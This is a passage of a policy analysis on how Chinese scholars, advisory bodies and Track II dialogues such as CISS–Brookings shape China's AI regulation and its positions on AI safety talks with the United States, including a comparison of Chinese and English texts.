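Sheehan describes Chinese AI regulation as a funnel. A change such as the release of ChatGPT creates a problem. Xi's priorities and Party ideology determine how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists and companies then argue about solutions, and the bureaucracy turns some of their ideas into rules. Ideas often move back and forth between these stages. The Cyberspace Administration of China has been the most active drafter. It brings a problem to the Party's Central Committee, borrows experts from other ministries' think tanks to help write a draft, and then asks other ministries to sign the final version.

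Outsiders have changed several rules this way. Scholars and journalists documented how algorithms pushed food delivery workers into dangerous conditions, and the 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms included protections for those workers. The technology company Tencent popularised "deep synthesis" as a more neutral term for deepfakes, and the CAC used it in the title of its 2022 regulation. In April 2023 the CAC published draft rules that required generative AI to produce "true and accurate" content, which no company could guarantee. After scholars and companies debated the draft, the final version in July was much less strict. The government also wanted faster economic growth that year, so the critics may have won partly because they asked for something officials already wanted.

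These cases support the view that China has a real debate within limits, but they all concern domestic rules. A scholar who criticises draft rules on chatbots can point to Chinese companies and users. China has not published a draft of its position for talks with Washington, so anyone who wants to change that position has to use less visible channels.

The internal report is probably the most common of these. A scholar writes a few pages for officials, and a senior leader who likes them may add a written instruction (批示) for a ministry to act. CISS lists policy suggestions for decision-makers among its purposes. This channel is very hard to study because the reports stay private. Scholars also have some reason to exaggerate their influence, and their claims are hard to check because officials don't have a reason to confirm them.

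There is more evidence from advisory committees. Xue Lan of Tsinghua chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms, which called for human control of AI two years before Xi did. Singer and colleagues call Xue an important outside adviser to the State Council. They also point out that university presidents are generally Party officials, so research tends to follow national goals.

Politburo study sessions give an expert the most direct access to the leadership. Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University lectured at the April 2025 session on AI. By custom, the lecturer also offers policy suggestions. The Party does not publish the lectures, so outsiders cannot tell whether Zheng suggested the monitoring and emergency systems that Xi asked for that day.

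The best recent cases are standards and voluntary pledges. An industry alliance guided by the industry ministry wrote the domestic pledge of December 2024, a Chinese counterpart to the Seoul commitments of that May. The Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax later joined Zhipu in signing the Seoul commitments. The phrase "preventing loss of control" appeared in the standards committee's 2025 framework ten months before Xi used it in Shanghai. In both cases specialists put an idea into an official or semi-official document within about a year, but neither document bound any company.

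### What CnAISDA can promise

CnAISDA is an example of experts creating an institution without gaining much power. The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute became public in June 2024, when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised it at a conference in Beijing and several Chinese panellists welcomed it. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the institute, and websites appeared claiming to represent one. The association debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit.

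Its best-known backers are Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng Yi and Fu Ying, and its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. It also includes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, all of which test models. Its most unusual member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which belongs to the industry ministry and coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that the center may provide administrative support or argue for development among the many people concerned with safety.

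Fu wrote that the government supported the association's founding. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish which ministry gave the support, though they think it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission. In June 2025 the association seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. By comparison, Britain's institute began with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees.

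If an American agency asked CnAISDA to arrange a joint test of a Chinese model before its release, the association could introduce the Americans to its members' testers, help agree on a method and advise the Chinese government to take part. It couldn't order a developer such as DeepSeek to hand over the model, or promise that the CAC would delay the launch if the model failed. The Entity List would also make it hard for the Americans to work with the Beijing academy. A third country might be a useful go-between, since Singapore has already worked with the academy on tests that try to provoke AI systems into misbehaving.

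The association's weakness suits the government, which can join foreign discussions without imposing new duties on Chinese companies. That fits the managed-messaging reading. But several of the association's backers were warning about catastrophic risk years before it existed, and the launch gave them a better platform at home. At the launch, Fu also defended open models against the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, who thinks releasing powerful ones could be catastrophic. She argued that people can find faults more easily in a model they can inspect. This may well be her own view, but it also helps Chinese companies.

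### Seven years of talks with Brookings

CISS and the Brookings Institution began an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by February 2026. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* says that the two teams met in neutral countries, with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian charity. The American side has included Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon from 2021 to 2023. The Chinese side includes Xiao Qian and CISS director Da Wei.

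The teams spent a surprising amount of time on vocabulary. They found early on that they used key terms differently, and they published a shared glossary in August 2024. According to China Daily, Dong Ting of CISS said agreeing on definitions was only part of the purpose. She also wanted to learn why the two sides defined a term differently, since that might show where they saw different risks.

The topics became more specific over time. CISS (2024) reports that the tenth round, in Bali, covered terms, scenarios and cooperation on AI governance. At the thirteenth, in Dubai in November 2025, the teams used specific scenarios to discuss how to sort AI risks by severity, according to CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). CISS (2026) lists the meaning of "loss of control" and misuse by non-state actors among the subjects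 of the Munich round three months later.

Members of both delegations have also published on military AI, including Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. CISS's June 2026 collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), draws on the earlier rounds. Its five essays cover safety cooperation, routes to general AI, military uses and disinformation. The essays present Chinese views, and the Americans did not sign them.

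The dialogue's most important claimed influence is on nuclear weapons policy. The two teams agreed that humans should control launch decisions before Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in Lima in November 2024. In a webinar two months later, Brookings (2025) said it was proud of this. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* goes further, saying the unofficial talks laid the groundwork for the leaders' decision.

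The order of events fits that claim but doesn't prove it. The American government had already adopted the principle in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. Kahl ran policy at the Pentagon when it prepared that review, so he could just as easily have brought the idea from the government to the unofficial talks as the other way round. Biden's officials would probably have asked China for such a statement even if CISS and Brookings had never met.

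The talks may have helped in a smaller way, by showing each government which wording the other side's experts could accept. Better evidence would be a Chinese negotiator's account, an internal report that recommended the principle, or an unusual phrase that appeared first in the dialogue and then in the statement, but none of these is public.

The same caution applies to later topics. CISS and Brookings discussed misuse by non-state actors in Munich three months before Bessent put the subject on the official agenda. The disclosure of Claude Mythos between those two events is enough to explain his interest. The Munich meeting seems more likely to have helped the Chinese side prepare, because CISS scholars had already discussed the subject with Americans and could explain it to Chinese officials when Bessent raised it.

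Two other channels bring in people closer to government. In February 2025, the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, which conducts unofficial diplomacy alongside the Foreign Ministry, held the third meeting of its AI dialogue with Americans by video. Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held Successfully* (2025) lists as participants Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, and Jiang Xiaojuan, a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council. Xue Lan also took part.

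In October 2025, Chinese and American experts and former officials met in Beijing for off-the-record talks on the digital economy, including semiconductors. They still produced a joint text, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Chinese participants can therefore endorse shared conclusions on a subject that includes chips, at least when both sides expect to do so.

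Xue and a few others at Tsinghua appear repeatedly in these lists. Americans who attend several dialogues may mistake repeated meetings with the same small group for broad agreement among Chinese experts. But such a group can also carry an idea quickly from an unofficial meeting to a government committee, because some of its members attend both.

### Comparing the texts

Anyone who reads both languages can check the managed-messaging interpretation by comparing what the same author publishes in Chinese and in English. The best passages to compare are the title, the first paragraph, the sentences about what each government should do, and any promise that could be verified later. The table covers the text CnAISDA presented in Paris and two essays from the CISS collection, with literal translations of the Chinese.

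| Text | English version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA's name | "Safety" comes before "development" | 发展与安全: "development and safety" |
| CnAISDA on catastrophic or existential risks | Set "early warning thresholds" | 进行预警: "give early warning" |
| CnAISDA on false information | Combat "manipulation of public opinion and disinformation" | 制作与传播虚假信息: "making and spreading false information" |
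| Xiao's title | AI safety is where cooperation "still matters" | 不应忽视的合作议题: "a topic for cooperation that should not be neglected" |
| Xiao on the coming summit | "Many expect" AI to feature prominently | 也有观点认为: "there is also a view" that the leaders will mention AI |
| Dong's title | Begins "Beyond Accusation" | No such phrase |

CnAISDA's English version refers to a threshold, which a government could later be accused of ignoring, while the Chinese version makes a much vaguer promise to give warning. The English version also names the manipulation of public opinion, an awkward subject in a country where the state openly guides public opinion. Both differences would please a foreign audience. But the Chinese version, like the English, mentions catastrophic and existential risks (灾难性或生存性风险), so the association did not reserve the most alarming idea for foreigners.

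Xiao's Chinese and English versions are much closer. The Chinese opening is a little more careful about predicting what the leaders would discuss, which is normal for a Chinese scholar writing before a summit, but the safety argument hardly changes. Since Sun Chenghao is slightly bolder in Chinese than in English, the CISS collection gives little support to the idea that its contributors express concern about AI only to foreigners. However, the centre published both versions together, and contributors who expect readers to compare them have a reason to keep them alike.

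Xiao wrote her essay in the collection before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. CISS dated the collection June, but the essay still refers to the "upcoming visit." She writes that China has repeatedly shown it is open to dialogue on AI safety, and she asks Washington, but not Beijing, to change its mindset.

Her next long article appeared in *Foreign Policy* after the leaders agreed to talk and about three weeks before they met again in Washington. She now complained that Beijing had not publicly set out an agenda. In the English text on CISS's website, she described "growing policy contradictions on both sides" and worried about a cycle of retaliation. The centre posted a Chinese translation on 3 September, marked it for reference only and put the English original underneath.

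She became more critical of her own side. If the state had managed her message closely, she would probably have praised the new dialogue and criticized only the Americans. The summit may have made her criticism safer, because Xi had approved the dialogue and she was urging officials to prepare for it properly. Before the summit, the same complaint could have sounded like criticism of a policy. *Foreign Policy*'s editors may also have wanted a more balanced article. Later that month she told *Global Times* that Anthropic's chief executive wanted restrictions on China partly for commercial reasons, so she adjusts her emphasis to the outlet, as authors in most countries do.

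Xiao's articles best fit the debate-within-limits reading, but one author can't settle the matter, and she has unusual standing. CnAISDA's launch text somewhat supports the managed-messaging reading. The private-advice reading is the hardest to test this way, because a bold proposal sent only to officials would not be published in either language.

### What people say and what they leave out

Chinese participants speak freely about incident notices, human control of nuclear weapons and criminals who misuse AI. They disagree in print about the details, such as whether to ban AI from nuclear systems entirely or ban only some uses. They can also depart a little from the official line. China says it does not seek an AI arms race, but Qi Haotian of Peking University writes in the CISS collection that neither China nor the United States is willing to look weak in military AI. He warns that both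 could "win the race but lose security".

They discuss pauses much less often. Huang Tiejun and Zeng Yi backed one in 2023, and *China Daily* has printed Zeng's case for going slowly on superintelligence, so a scientist of his reputation can evidently say this in a state newspaper. The scholars who write about diplomacy rarely make this argument, and their proposals almost never include an agreed limit on computing power.

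In their agendas, Xiao, Sun and Cai Cuihong do not criticise the Party's control of AI, for example by asking whether political tests leave companies too little time for other safety work. Nor do they invite foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories. Scientists such as Andrew Yao come closest to doing so, having signed joint statements in favour of red lines that others can verify, but without saying who would visit whose laboratory.

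People may be silent because they agree with the government, are cautious or don't care about the subject. Many probably agree with the government about inspections. Cai openly rejects intrusive audits, and Chinese scholars can worry about spying without any pressure from censors. Caution better explains the silence about Party control, since the subject is plainly political and obviously risky to raise. It is harder to explain why so few people mention limits on computing power. An equal cap might even help China, so experts who had considered it would have some reason to say so. They may think Washington would never agree, fear that the proposal would look like giving up on development, or not have studied it.

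A signal from senior leaders would help to separate these explanations. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings as saying that a "green light from the top in China" matters. If a senior official mentioned a limit on computing power and Chinese scholars published detailed plans for one within weeks, they would probably have been holding back. If they wrote nothing, they would more likely be indifferent. If they argued against the official, that would be good evidence that they disagreed with the idea and had more room than most foreigners assume.
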